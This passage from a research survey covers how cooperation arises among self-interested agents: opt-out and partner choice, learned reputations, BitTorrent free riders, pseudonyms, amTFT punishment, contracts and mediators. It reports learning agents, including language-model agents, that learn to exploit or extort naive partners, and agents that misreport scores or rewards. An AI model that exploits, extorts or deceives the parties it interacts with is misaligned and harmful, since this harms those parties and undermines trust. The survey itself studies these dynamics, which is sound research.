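When *r* is above 2 and agents copy others in proportion to how much better those others do, each type's payoff over the cycles averages exactly σ in the long run, the same as if the public good had never existed. This is still better than the 0 agents would get if they had to take part and all defected.

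Cooperators do better on a grid where agents meet only their neighbours. In simulations with σ at 1, Hauert and colleagues found that cooperators survived whenever *r* was above 2, but needed an *r* of about 3.9 when participation was compulsory. Above about 4.17, the loners died out and cooperators survived without them. At low values of *r*, however, the average payoff fell below σ, so the population would have been better off if nobody had played.

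### Leaving before or after the partner acts

Loners decide whether to join without knowing anything about the other participants. The option not to play can still help if the agents that choose to play differ from those that don't. In *Social-Welfare, Cooperators Advantage, and the Option of Not Playing the Game*, Orbell and Dawes (1993) argued that freedom not to play a prisoner's dilemma can raise social welfare and favour people who intend to cooperate. People tend to assume that others are like themselves, so cooperators expect to meet cooperators and may be more willing to play. If they are, they meet one another more often. Orbell and Dawes's experiments supported the idea.

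*Entry or Exit?* (Nosenzo and Tufano, 2015) compared this option with a right to leave after seeing what the partner has done. Two players each had 20 tokens. A token was worth 3 points to a player who kept it, or 2 points to each player if it went into a shared account. Each player got 80 points if both shared everything and 60 if both shared nothing. Some pairs had to play. In others, either player could opt out, before or after the contributions, which gave each player 61 points.

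| Option | Average share of tokens contributed | Players who contributed nothing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 43% |
| Opt out before contributing | 22% | 50% |
| Opt out after seeing contributions | 47% | 25% |

The option to opt out beforehand made no difference to contributions, even when Nosenzo and Tufano raised its value to 70 points and half of the subjects took it. The players who stayed in contributed 22 per cent. Orbell and Dawes's result may differ because the experiments differed, so it is unclear how reliably an entry option sorts cooperators from defectors.

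A right to cancel a round after seeing both moves, leaving both agents with 0, would make mutual cooperation an equilibrium of a single round of the running game, with no need for patience. A cooperator whose partner had defected would cancel, so defecting against a cooperator would bring 0 instead of 10, while cooperating would bring 2. But the parties must be able to reverse the exchange, as they can when a shop takes back goods and returns the money. A right to cancel would not help an agent whose secret has been leaked, because the leak can't be undone.

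Cancelling is less effective if agents can choose how much to contribute. If both players in the experiment plan to contribute 10 tokens, for 70 points each, one can cut its contribution to 6 and get 74. The other still gets 62, one more than it would get by cancelling, so a self-interested player accepts. The other player can make cuts too, so contributions keep falling. Nosenzo and Tufano predict that self-interested players would contribute no more than two tokens each. The students contributed more than nine on average, probably because they expected partners to cancel out of resentment. Those who did cancel mostly wanted to retaliate against free riders, a motive that a self-interested program would lack.

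### Choosing partners

*Repeated games with partner choice* describes how the freedom to leave one partner and look for another lets a defector escape punishment but also lets a victim get away from the defector. In the running game, a defector that could find a new, unsuspecting cooperator every round would get 10 each time, so no amount of patience would make it cooperate. Whether partner choice helps therefore depends on what agents know about one another.

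*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) studied learning programs trained only to raise their own reward. Every round, each agent saw only the other agents' last moves, picked a partner and played a prisoner's dilemma with it. Both players scored 3 if they both cooperated and 1 if they both defected, while a lone defector scored 4 and its partner 0.

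When agents were paired at random, they soon learned to defect and kept defecting. Agents that could choose their partners also learned to defect at first. After about 2,500 training episodes, they had learned to pick partners that had just cooperated and then exploit them. From about 5,000 episodes on, more agents learned to defect against a partner whose last move was defection, which reduced the reward for exploitation. By 10,000 episodes, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome, and about 90 per cent of the chosen partners had cooperated in their previous round. After 15,000 episodes, most encounters were mutually cooperative.

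Withholding only partly protected cooperators here, because an agent could not refuse to play with another that had picked it. Defectors could still choose cooperators, and tit-for-tat stopped them. But agents that retaliated were less likely to be picked in the next round, because others saw only their last move and could not tell a justified defection from any other. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and, for a while, earned the most.

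The payoffs also made it attractive to be picked. An extra encounter brought at least 0 and usually more, so popular cooperators could profit even if some of their partners defected. In the running game, by contrast, a cooperator loses 10 each time a defector picks it, so popularity would be dangerous unless agents could also turn partners down.

The outcome depended on how often the agents tried random actions. Agents that did so too rarely never reached the cooperative phase, while those that did so too often reached it sooner but cooperated less. In Dasgupta and Musolesi's later experiments, where punishing a defector brought the punisher a net loss, partner choice was not enough to prevent defection.

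*Learning partner selection rules that sustain cooperation* (2024) notes that studies of partner choice usually assume an agent can pick any partner without that partner's consent and can observe the past decisions of the entire population. It examines a weaker option, in which an agent can only leave its current partner and be paired at random with an available one.

### Reputations that agents learn

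Agents that cannot watch everyone can still share what they have seen. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) built agents that each keep a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. Each agent updates its scores from its own encounters and from its neighbours' scores, which reach it as gossip. The agents learned from their rewards in the game which behaviour should earn a good score and how to treat an agent that has one, since the developers specified neither.

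The main test was a donation game, in which a donor can give up 0.3 so that the recipient gains 0.5. Defecting only withholds help, so the recipient gains nothing but isn't harmed. In one experiment, a learning agent joined nine agents that followed fixed rules and helped only those with a score above 0.5. Without the learning agent, all nine would have ended up refusing to help. The learning agent cooperated until its score was high enough for them to help it. It also gave them better scores in return. These scores spread through the network, and the nine began to help one another.

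When all ten agents were learners, they cooperated 73 per cent of the time on a network where a few agents had many connections. With the same amount of training, the rate fell to 40 per cent for 30 agents and 34 per cent for 60. Song and colleagues suspect that gossip takes longer to spread through a larger network. The ten agents' cooperation rate also fell, to 47 per cent, when they could spread false gossip by misreporting their scores to one another.

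The agents did not always learn a sensible standard. When every agent was connected to every other, they tended to lower a partner's score after it cooperated and raise it after it defected. Two such agents alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, so they earn half of what they would by always cooperating.

Song and colleagues argue that nobody gains by departing from this pattern, but in their own example an agent would gain if it gave later rounds even slightly less weight than earlier ones. An agent that defects when it should cooperate gets 0.5, then loses 0.3 in the next round. If both rounds count equally, its total of 0.2 is the same as if it had cooperated in the first round and defected with its partner in the second.

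### File sharing

File-sharing networks put withholding into practice on a large scale. On Gnutella, which appeared in 2000, users searched one another's computers for files and downloaded them directly. People who shared files gave up bandwidth and got nothing in return, since those who shared none could download just as much. Eytan Adar and Bernardo Huberman sampled the network's messages over 24 hours for *Free Riding on Gnutella* (2000) and found that almost 70 per cent of users shared no files. The most active 1 per cent of sharing computers supplied nearly half of all responses to searches.

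BitTorrent, which the programmer Bram Cohen released in 2001, links what users receive to what they give. It splits a file into pieces, so that people downloading the same file have something to trade. Each user's program uploads to only a few others at a time. Every ten seconds it selects those that have recently uploaded to it fastest and refuses the rest until the next review. The program loses nothing by refusing, because it can use the bandwidth for a better partner. It also keeps one place for a user chosen regardless of past uploads, and changes that user every 30 seconds. This lets newcomers with nothing to trade get started, and the program may find a faster partner.

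Researchers soon built programs that exploited these rules. BitThief, which Thomas Locher and colleagues presented in *Free Riding in BitTorrent is Cheap* (2006), uploads no real data. It contacts as many users as possible and downloads through the places reserved for newcomers and from people who keep uploading after their own downloads finish. BitTyrant uploads, but tries to give each partner only enough to keep that partner uploading in return. In *Do Incentives Build Robustness in BitTorrent?* (2007), Michael Piatek and colleagues reported that BitTyrant gave a user with a one-megabit connection a median performance gain of 70 per cent.

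BitTyrant gives its partners just enough to make them stay, like the player who contributes 6 tokens instead of 10. Piatek and colleagues also found that if everyone used such a program strategically, average performance could be worse than with the ordinary program. BitTorrent remained very successful despite this, so a rule can be useful even if agents can exploit it.

### Benefits that nobody can withhold

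A BitTorrent client can refuse to upload to a particular user, but some benefits reach everyone or no one. In the river-cleaning game Clean Up, an agent that cleans cannot withhold the resulting apples from agents that never clean. It can only stop cleaning, which also hurts the agents that do their share.

A designer may be able to make such a benefit exclusive, for example by fencing the orchard and admitting only agents that clean. If that is impossible, the remaining threat is to punish individuals. Even then, letting agents decline to join the common project can reduce the cost of punishment. According to *The take-it-or-leave-it option allows small penalties to overcome social dilemmas*, penalties can then establish cooperation in a group of *n* at 1/*n* of the cost required when everyone has to take part.

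### Defectors that return under new names

Refusal and punishment both depend on recognising the offender. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied what happens when anyone can change names for free, as on much of the internet. In their model, members of a large population meet at random each period and play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Newcomers replace a share α of the players each period. Everyone can look up what each name has done.

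If names are permanent, players can keep cooperation almost complete by defecting against anyone who broke the rules in the previous period and cooperating with everyone else. But if players can change names at will, one can defect and return under a new name with a clean record. In the running game, a defector that took a new name for every meeting would get 10 each time, even if all the other agents were punishers.

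The players could all defect after anyone defects, which would punish a defector even under a new name. But a single mistake would then end cooperation for everybody. In a population of 1,000 where each player makes a mistake once in 1,000 rounds on average, almost two rounds in three would contain at least one mistake.

A sturdier solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates and the established player defects just often enough that nobody gains by misbehaving and starting again under a new name. If a tenth of the players leave in each period, established players defect in about 58 per cent of these meetings. Newcomers on eBay accepted a milder version. A seller might post goods immediately to a buyer with a good record but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear.

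Dues reduce total welfare, because honest newcomers suffer along with returning defectors. With a tenth of the players leaving in each period, the average payoff is about 0.95 instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does substantially better, provided that less than 30 per cent of players leave per period. An established name has to be worth enough more than a new one to outweigh the gain from defecting. The least wasteful way to create this difference is to transfer payoff from newcomers to established players. Letting newcomers start with small exchanges and build up trust is less efficient, because nobody receives the payoff that newcomers give up.

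The same reasoning gives the dues for the running game. Suppose a newcomer pays an amount *F* on joining and then gets 2 per round. Defecting brings an extra 8 now but means paying *F* again in the next round, so *F* must be at least 8/δ. A newcomer will pay no more than membership is worth to it, which is 2/(1 − δ). With δ at 0.9, any *F* between about 8.9 and 20 works. The two limits meet at δ = 0.8, and below that no amount works. Permanent refusal has the same threshold, because a defector that rejoins at the highest dues a newcomer would accept gets a net 0, the same as its outside option.

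Dues can also be an entry fee in money, which wastes nothing if someone else receives it. But players differ in what they can afford, so a fee high enough to deter a rich defector may keep out poor cooperators. It may also keep out people who expect to stay only briefly.

Friedman and Resnick therefore proposed names that people cannot replace. An intermediary certifies one name per person for each community, using a blind signature, a cryptographic method that lets it certify the name without seeing it. Players defect against anyone who lacks a certified name, which gives everyone a reason to use theirs. They stay anonymous, but they cannot escape their record in a community by changing names. For software agents, the certificate would have to belong to the principal, because a principal that could get one for each new agent could escape a bad record by creating another agent.

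## Aiming at welfare while punishing defection

A designer can still use a welfare function to decide what its agents should aim for. In the running game, the sum and the Nash product are both highest when both players cooperate, so an agent built to pursue either starts by cooperating. It then needs a rule for partners that defect, such as defecting in return or refusing to play. The welfare-maximising agents described earlier cooperated unconditionally, so a defector could exploit them in every round.

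Against a partner that always defects, a conditional cooperator loses 10 only once. If it defects from then on, it loses 5 in each later round, the same as an agent that had defected all along. Finding out whether the partner will cooperate therefore adds 5 to its total loss.

Such a rule is easy to write for the running example, a game with only two actions, "cooperate" and "defect". In most real settings, actions aren't labelled this way. A warehouse robot makes thousands of small movements, and its partner has to work out whether they amount to cooperation.

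### Keeping account of a partner's gains

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, offered a method for games of this kind, which they called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT. Before it meets a partner, the agent practises against a copy of itself and learns two policies (a policy is a rule that picks an action in every situation). To learn a cooperative policy, both copies receive the sum of their rewards. To learn a selfish policy, each receives only its own. The agent then plays the real game as follows:

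1. It begins with the cooperative policy.
2. When its partner does something that the cooperative policy would not have done, it simulates the rest of the game many times, both with the partner's actual move and with the cooperative one. The difference in the partner's average reward is the partner's gain from deviating.
3. It adds this gain to a running account.
4. When the account passes a set threshold, it switches to the selfish policy for long enough that the partner loses more than α times what it gained, where α is a number above 1.
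5. It clears the account and goes back to cooperating.

In the running game, the partner gains 8 by defecting and loses 7 in each round of mutual defection. If later rounds count in full, the agent punishes for two rounds when α is 1.5, because the partner's total loss of 14 is more than 1.5 times its gain, which is 12. When α is 2, the agent punishes for three rounds.

Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that a partner does best to cooperate with this agent if permanent cooperation is always worth more to the partner than permanent defection, by a margin of more than *d*/δ. Here *d* is the most it can gain from a single deviation. For the running game, the condition is

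7/(1 − δ) > 8/δ, which means δ > 8/15

This is also the threshold for punishment that lasts forever, even though amTFT always forgives eventually. The thresholds are the same because the agent can make each punishment longer if its partner is less patient. The proof assumes that the agent calculates without error and that the partner's best reply to the selfish policy is also to be selfish, as in the running game.

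amTFT returns to cooperation after a punishment whatever its partner did during it, so a partner that always defects can exploit it repeatedly. With two-round punishments in the running game, this defector gets 10, −5 and −5 in each cycle. That averages 0 per round, less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. But the amTFT agent averages about −6.7, which is worse than the −5 it would get by always defecting. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest raising α after every punishment.

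The method was tested in Coins, a game in which two players move around a small board where red and blue coins appear. A player gets 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is in the other player's colour, the other player loses 2. Their combined score is highest if both take only their own colour. The table shows the average score of the agent on the left against each partner.

| | Cooperative partner | Selfish partner | amTFT partner |
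|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperative agent** | 68 | −56 | 65 |
| **Selfish agent** | 109 | 2 | 32 |
| **amTFT agent** | 69 | −14 | 63 |

Against an unconditional cooperator, selfishness raised an agent's score from 68 to 109. Against amTFT, it lowered the score from 65 to 32.

Another agent in the tournament judged its partner by actions instead of gains. It defected permanently once the partner made a move that the agent's own cooperative policy would not have made. When two of these agents played each other, they scored only 2 each, no better than two selfish agents. A player can usually reach a coin by several equally good routes, and this agent treated any route but its own as a defection.

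The other test was a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2, so their combined total is highest if nobody scores. Agents trained to cooperate hit the ball gently back and forth. Two amTFT agents did almost as well, and amTFT lost far less to selfish players than a pure cooperator did. The evidence that amTFT gave partners a reason to cooperate is weaker here, because one of the paper's tables shows a gain of 2.5 points for a partner that cooperates, while another implies no gain.

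Lerer and Peysakhovich also paired amTFT with a selfish program that was still learning to play Coins. The program learned to cooperate, while learners paired with a pure cooperator learned to exploit it. amTFT and its partner both earned more than two selfish agents would have, so even an owner who cared only about its own score would have had a reason to choose amTFT.

### A contest between learning algorithms

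amTFT trained in advance on a copy of the game. *Towards Cooperative Learning Equilibrium in Reinforcement Learning*, a June 2020 working draft by Clifton and Riché, instead considers agents that enter an unknown environment and learn while they play. It also asks whether rival principals would choose such agents.

In this model, two principals simultaneously submit learning algorithms, and each receives the long-run average reward its algorithm earns. A learning equilibrium, an idea Brafman and Tennenholtz introduced in 2003, is a pair of algorithms such that neither principal could do better by submitting a different one. This is a stricter condition than the learners settling into an equilibrium of the game itself, because even if they do, a principal might have gained by submitting a different algorithm.

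Clifton and Riché's algorithm divides time into blocks. In a cooperative block, the agent first learns which joint policy maximises the welfare function and then follows its own part of that policy. If the other agent departs from its part at any point, the next block is a punishment block, in which the agent learns and then uses the policy that keeps the other's payoff as low as possible. After that it cooperates again. Clifton and Riché chose limited punishments so that a defection would not end cooperation permanently.

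Their theorem covers games with two players. If both submit this algorithm, the pair is a learning equilibrium and reaches a welfare optimum, or at least a local one that no small change improves. The main conditions are:

- Each agent sees the other's actions and rewards, and can verify whether those actions follow the cooperative algorithm.
- Each agent can hold the other to a payoff below the one it gets at the welfare optimum.
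- The agents learn both policies fast enough, and the share of time they spend learning shrinks towards zero.
- The environment eventually recovers from anything the agents do.

Clifton and Riché consider the last condition unrealistic and perhaps the most serious limit on applying the result. For example, a robot that burns down the warehouse violates this condition. The running game meets the condition on punishment because −5 and the 0 that an agent would get by leaving are both less than 2. The conditions don't include patience because a one-time gain has no effect on a long-run average.

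Repeated gains do affect the average, however, and the proof seems to leave them out. An agent that follows the algorithm keeps cooperating until the end of a block even if its partner defects at the start, but the partner's payoff in that block is calculated in the proof as if it had cooperated. If successive blocks are about equally long, which the conditions allow, a partner in the running game that defected throughout every cooperative block would get 10 there and −5 in the punishment block that followed. Its average would be 2.5, compared with 2 from cooperating. If punishment blocks were twice as long as cooperative ones, the average from defecting would fall to 0, which would remove the advantage.

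In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two copies of a simplified version of the algorithm learned to cooperate. When one copy played a naive learner, which adjusts to its partner's current behaviour as if it were fixed, both defected. In Coins, two copies again cooperated fully, taking only coins of their own colour. The naive learner did worse against the algorithm than the copies did with each other, but the algorithm's own payoffs against the naive learner were also very low.

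Clifton and Riché's algorithm punished the naive learner but did not teach it to cooperate, whereas amTFT had taught a selfish learner to do so in the same game. This may be because the amTFT agent had finished training before it met the learner, while Clifton and Riché's agent was still learning how to cooperate and how to punish.

### Inferring defection from behaviour

An agent in an open system can rarely verify which algorithm its partner runs, so Clifton and Riché gave the agents in their experiments a statistical test. Each agent kept two explanations of its partner's recent actions: the series of policies the partner would have followed if it had been learning to maximise welfare, and the series that fitted the actions best.

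The agent then drew 50 random samples of 20 actions from the last 200 and calculated how probable each explanation made them. If the cooperative explanation made the actions less probable in at least 95 per cent of the samples, the agent concluded that its partner was defecting. It averaged this comparison over the last 20 steps to avoid concluding too quickly.

Any such test can raise a false alarm, so that the agent punishes a cooperator, or miss a real defection. Longer punishments reduce the harm from missed defections but increase the harm from false alarms, as the running game shows. The table treats the two mistakes separately, on the assumptions that later rounds count in full and that both agents defect during a punishment.

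| Rounds of punishment | Share of defections the test must catch to deter | Average payoff if a false alarm follows every 20 rounds of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 1.36 |
| 3 | 38% | 1.09 |
| 5 | 23% | 0.60 |

The settings of amTFT involve a similar trade-off. A higher threshold on the account makes the agent more tolerant of its own estimation errors, but it also lets the partner keep small gains. A higher α deters defection more strongly but makes every wrongful punishment longer.

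Clifton and Riché report that their test needed a lot of tuning. It became unstable when the estimated policies were too predictable. In Coins, an agent could also mistake a different but equally good route to a coin for defection, the same error that caused the agent judging by actions to fail. Clifton and Riché dealt with this by keeping the agents' policies partly random.

### Disagreement over the welfare function

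Even a perfect test for defection needs a definition of cooperation, which in these constructions comes from the welfare function. Suppose A and B can agree on an outcome worth 10 to A and 1 to B, or on one worth 5 to each. If they fail to agree, both get 0.

| Outcome (A, B) | Sum | Nash product |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 1 | 11 | 10 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 25 |

If A's designer chose the sum and B's designer the Nash product, A will aim for the first outcome and B for the second. Each agent is trying to do what is best for both, but each sees the other as defecting. If both respond by punishing, they both end up with nothing.

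Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement. It arises in games that favour one player. In the running game, the usual welfare functions agree. More generally, when a game treats both players alike, the players can choose an outcome by tossing a coin that both can see, and this is acceptable under every impartial welfare function. A welfare function is impartial if swapping the players' names does not change the score.

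In the simplest example, two players choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. They get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, 2 each if both choose Stravinsky, and nothing if they choose differently. Bach gives the higher total payoff, Stravinsky gives the worse-off player more, and a fair coin toss between the two gives the highest Nash product (the product of the players' expected payoffs), 3 × 1.5 = 4.5.

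Welfare functions can still rule out some demands. If the choice were between (15, 10) and (1, 11), every reasonable impartial function would prefer the first outcome, so a player that held out for the second could not defend its demand as fair.

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. Some agents used amTFT with a welfare function that was either the sum of payoffs or a function that also penalises inequality. Others used LOLA, which chooses an agent's updates by predicting how they will affect its partner's learning. In the prisoner's dilemma and Coins, separately trained agents generally cooperated. In the concert game and a lopsided version of Coins, pairs that pursued the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that pursued different ones did much worse.

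In the concert game, amTFT did not class its partner's choice as defection, but it had no way to change its own choice, so the players kept choosing different concerts. In the lopsided version of Coins, the players can take one coin together, which gives the highest total payoff but benefits one of them more. An agent that dislikes inequality sometimes lets the disadvantaged player take a different coin alone. An amTFT agent that maximised the total payoff classed some of these moves as defection and punished them.

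To fix this, Stastny and colleagues gave each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. If the partner's behaviour fits a different function on the list, the agent picks again from the list at random. It punishes only behaviour that fits none of them. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists had no function in common.

Flexible agents are easier to exploit, though. Suppose that A in the example above can either accept both functions or insist on the sum, that B can either accept both or insist on the product, and that two flexible agents reach either outcome with equal probability. Their expected payoffs are:

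| | B accepts both | B insists on the product |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts both** | 7.5, 3 | 5, 5 |
| **A insists on the sum** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each principal gains by insisting on its preferred welfare function if the other is flexible, but both get nothing if both insist. The principals therefore still disagree, now over how to design their agents instead of how to play the game. A self-interested principal can also choose the welfare function that favours it and present the choice as fair. Clifton and Riché would prefer the principals to agree on a welfare function before they deploy their agents, but then each principal may gain by misreporting its agent's rewards.

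### Learners that need to know less about their partners

These early methods all required knowledge of the partner's rewards. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta and colleagues, 2026) removed that requirement for two-player games. Its agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each of its actions, then estimates the partner's benefit by calculating what it would gain in the partner's position. It adds this estimate to its own expected reward to learn a cooperative policy and subtracts it to learn a hostile one. The agent switches to the hostile policy for a fixed time when its partner's actions have brought it much less than it would expect from a cooperator.

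The estimate makes sense only if both players have the same actions and face the same kind of game, but their payoffs can differ in size. Two copies of the cooperative version still reached the highest total payoff in matrix games where the two players' payoffs differed.

Morri and colleagues then paired their agent with a standard selfish learner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma where each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. With only the cooperative policy, their agent averaged 0.7 and the selfish learner 3.7. When the agent could switch between policies, the pair's total rose to 5.99 out of a maximum of 6, compared with 2 for a pair of selfish learners. The result was the same whether the agent had trained beforehand or learned both policies while playing. Clifton and Riché's agent, which also learned during play, had ended in mutual defection with a naive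 learner.

Switching helped less in a small version of the river-cleaning game Clean Up. The average total was 14 for two selfish learners, 16 when a selfish learner played with the switching agent, and 18 when it played with the unconditional cooperator. Results varied too much across the five runs to rank these two agents reliably. The players' main difficulty in this game is dividing the work of cleaning and picking, and a partner can't tell from punishment which job to take.

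Another line of research extends LOLA's opponent shaping, in which an agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what its partner learns. LOLA requires knowing the partner's rewards and knowing or estimating its policy, and it assumes a particular learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) instead give an agent a long history of games with the same partner. This history contains evidence of how the partner learns, so the agent doesn't need access to the partner's policy or learning rule.

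One proposed explanation for why self-interested shapers sometimes cooperate is that they try to extort each other. Against a naive learner, a shaper's best strategy is extortion, which means rewarding the learner just enough to make it cooperate while keeping most of the benefit. When two shapers try this on each other, each pushes the other towards cooperation.

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found the same process in agents with no special mechanism for shaping. The researchers trained sequence models, which predict or act based on everything that has happened so far, to maximise their own reward in prisoner's dilemmas of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against randomly chosen fixed strategies, and was not told which kind of partner it had. These agents came to cooperate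 with each other. Agents that trained only against another learner, or were told who their partner was, ended in mutual defection.

Because their partners varied, the agents had to work out during a game whom they were facing and adapt. To check this explanation, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that adapted in this way and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned to extort the frozen one. When two extorting agents then trained together, both moved towards cooperation, though neither had a welfare function or a programmed punishment. However, the experiments covered only the prisoner's dilemma, and the learning agents developed alongside one another, which rival developers' agents might not do.

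An agent that can shape its partner's behaviour won't necessarily do so for the partner's benefit. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, used automated search to find a learning rule that maximises an agent's own reward over its lifetime. Once deployed, the rule uses only the agent's own payoffs and what the agent has seen in play. In a tournament of five games, the rule had the best average score of the methods that played all five.

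In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent cooperated in 93.4 per cent of rounds with a copy of itself. With a naive learner, it ended up cooperating in only 16.4 per cent of rounds, while the learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent. In at least three-quarters of rounds against the learner, therefore, the agent got the payoff of 5 for exploiting a cooperator and the learner got nothing. Lee and colleagues then replayed the games with the agent's policy fixed at its final version from the first match. The learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds, so the agent had been drawing it into cooperation by changing its own behaviour over time.

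Language models can also shape a learning opponent. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), the shaping agent earned more than its opponent in every game tested, and one opponent earned less than it would have from mutual defection.

Two shapers can also do badly together. Lee and colleagues' tournament included the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and both lose if neither swerves. Two of the older shaping methods drove straight on, perhaps because they had trained only against naive learners and so learned mainly to exploit. The new rule did not swerve against them either, so these pairings mostly ended in a crash.

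Newer agents need less information than amTFT did, but the evidence for them comes mainly from two-player games. In these games, an agent knows who defected and can defect in return without harming anyone else.

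## Changing the rules: payments, contracts, mediators and restrictions

Punishment, refusal and opponent shaping all work within the existing rules of the game. A designer who runs the platform can change those rules, even without control over the agents or their goals. The designer can influence how much agents lose by defecting, who may act for whom, and which actions are possible.

In the running example, an agent gains 8 by defecting against a cooperator and 5 by defecting against a defector. A rule that removes both gains makes cooperation the better choice even in a single round, so the agents don't need to be patient or able to recognise each other later.

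### Promises from an outsider

*K-Implementation* (Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz, 2004) considers an outsider that can influence agents only by promising them payments that depend on what they do. It cannot forbid actions, fine anyone or enforce agreements, but the agents believe its promises.

Suppose an outsider promises to pay each agent 8.1 for cooperating with a cooperator and 5.1 for cooperating with a defector. Against a cooperator, an agent now gets 10.1 by cooperating and 10 by defecting. Against a defector, it gets −4.9 by cooperating and −5 by defecting. Both agents therefore cooperate, and the outsider pays 16.2.

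Monderer and Tennenholtz proved that the smallest budget for bringing about a particular outcome in this way is the sum of what each agent would gain by deviating from it alone. For mutual cooperation, that is 8 + 8 = 16 (the extra 0.2 only breaks ties), which is more than the 14 by which cooperation raises the agents' total payoff in the game, from −10 to 4. Making the promise to A alone costs only 5.1. A then cooperates, B defects, and the total rises from −10 to 0.

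An outsider can sometimes change what agents do by promising payments it never has to make. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting together gives each agent 2, gathering gives 1, and hunting alone gives −2. If an outsider promises 3.1 to anyone who hunts alone, that payoff rises to 1.1. Hunting is now better than gathering whatever the partner does, so both agents hunt and the outsider pays nothing. By Monderer and Tennenholtz's formula, an outsider can secure any outcome that is already an equilibrium in this way without paying. Such promises therefore help when agents avoid cooperating only because their partner might not cooperate, but they cannot stop an agent that gains by exploiting a cooperator.

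The promise should not be too generous. If the outsider offered 6, two agents could agree that one would hunt alone and collect the money. Their combined payoff would be 5, more than the 4 they would get by hunting together. A promise between 3 and 5 avoids this.

### Contracts between the agents

Agents can also pay each other. Suppose A and B sign a contract under which an agent that defects against a cooperator owes it an amount *t*. If both defect, their debts cancel. A's payoffs become:

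| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2 | *t* − 10 |
| **A defects** | 10 − *t* | −5 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating is better if 2 > 10 − *t*, so *t* must be more than 8. Against a defector, it is better if *t* − 10 > −5, so *t* must be more than 5. A penalty above 8 meets both conditions. Nobody then defects and nobody pays, so the contract achieves at no cost what an outsider would have to pay 16 for. (The self-interest level measures the necessary transfer differently, as a share of everything the agents gain or lose.)

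A smaller penalty can produce partial cooperation. If *t* is 6, an agent does better to defect when the other cooperates (4 instead of 2) and to cooperate when the other defects (−4 instead of −5). One agent may then cooperate while the other exploits it.

Both agents gain by signing a contract with a high enough penalty, and it matters that both have to agree. Tewolde and colleagues cite the economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie, who showed that agents cannot achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if each makes binding promises of payment without the other's consent.

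In the running game, suppose A and B each promise to pay the other 8.1 for cooperating. Both would then cooperate and get 2. But A can do better by instead promising to pay B 30 if A cooperates, and 5.1 if B cooperates while A defects. The first promise makes cooperation so expensive for A that B can be sure A will defect. B then gets −4.9 by cooperating and −5 by defecting, so it cooperates, and A gets 4.9 instead of 2. B would refuse A's promises if they took effect only when both agents accepted them.

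In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023) studied Markov games in which one agent proposes a contract and any other agent can veto it. They proved that if the proposer can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every equilibrium without empty threats gives the highest possible total reward.

The proposer aims for the highest total because it keeps the entire gain. The other agents accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than having none. In the running game, A could propose a penalty above 8 and a fee of 7 that B pays on signing. A would then get 9 and B would get −5, which is what B gets without a contract. If B could instead stay out and get 0, A could charge a fee of only 2, which would leave A with 4 and B with 0. Either way, the system reaches the optimum and B gains nothing. Christoffersen and colleagues show that trying to remedy this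 by letting several agents propose contracts removes the guarantee of reaching the optimum.

### Learning to use contracts

Christoffersen and colleagues also trained groups of two, four and eight agents to propose, accept and act under contracts in five games. In a prisoner's dilemma for groups, agents with contracts cooperated fully at every group size. Agents that trained separately without contracts ended up defecting. So did agents that could give each other part of their reward, because a selfish agent has no reason to give anything once the others have acted.

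Payments are sometimes essential. In one game, several cars approach a merge with an ambulance behind them. The ambulance loses 100 reward per time step and each car loses 1. Total reward is highest if the cars slow down and let the ambulance pass, but the cars would be worse off, so they would never agree to this without compensation. With a contract under which the ambulance pays the cars that let it through, total reward was much higher than without contracts.

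Ordinary training methods often failed in larger versions of the apple-picking games Clean Up and Harvest because agents had to judge contracts before they had learned how to act under them. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore had the agents spend the first nine-tenths of training under randomly chosen contracts, and only then learn which ones to propose and accept. With this method, groups of four and eight agents did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximise total reward. The controller was probably at a disadvantage because it had to search through every combination of the agents' actions.

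The researchers wrote the contract terms for each game and left the agents only one number to choose. In Clean Up, for example, the contract paid an agent for each piece of waste it removed, and the proposer set the payment per piece. A designer of a real system would first have to work out which actions are worth paying for.

### Mediators

A mediator makes cooperation possible without payments. It is a program to which agents can delegate their move, and its strategy is announced in advance. In the running example, a suitable mediator cooperates for both agents if both delegate. If only one delegates, the mediator defects for that agent.

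| | B delegates | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A delegates** | 2, 2 | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |
| **A cooperates** | −10, 10 | 2, 2 | −10, 10 |
| **A defects** | −5, −5 | 10, −10 | −5, −5 |

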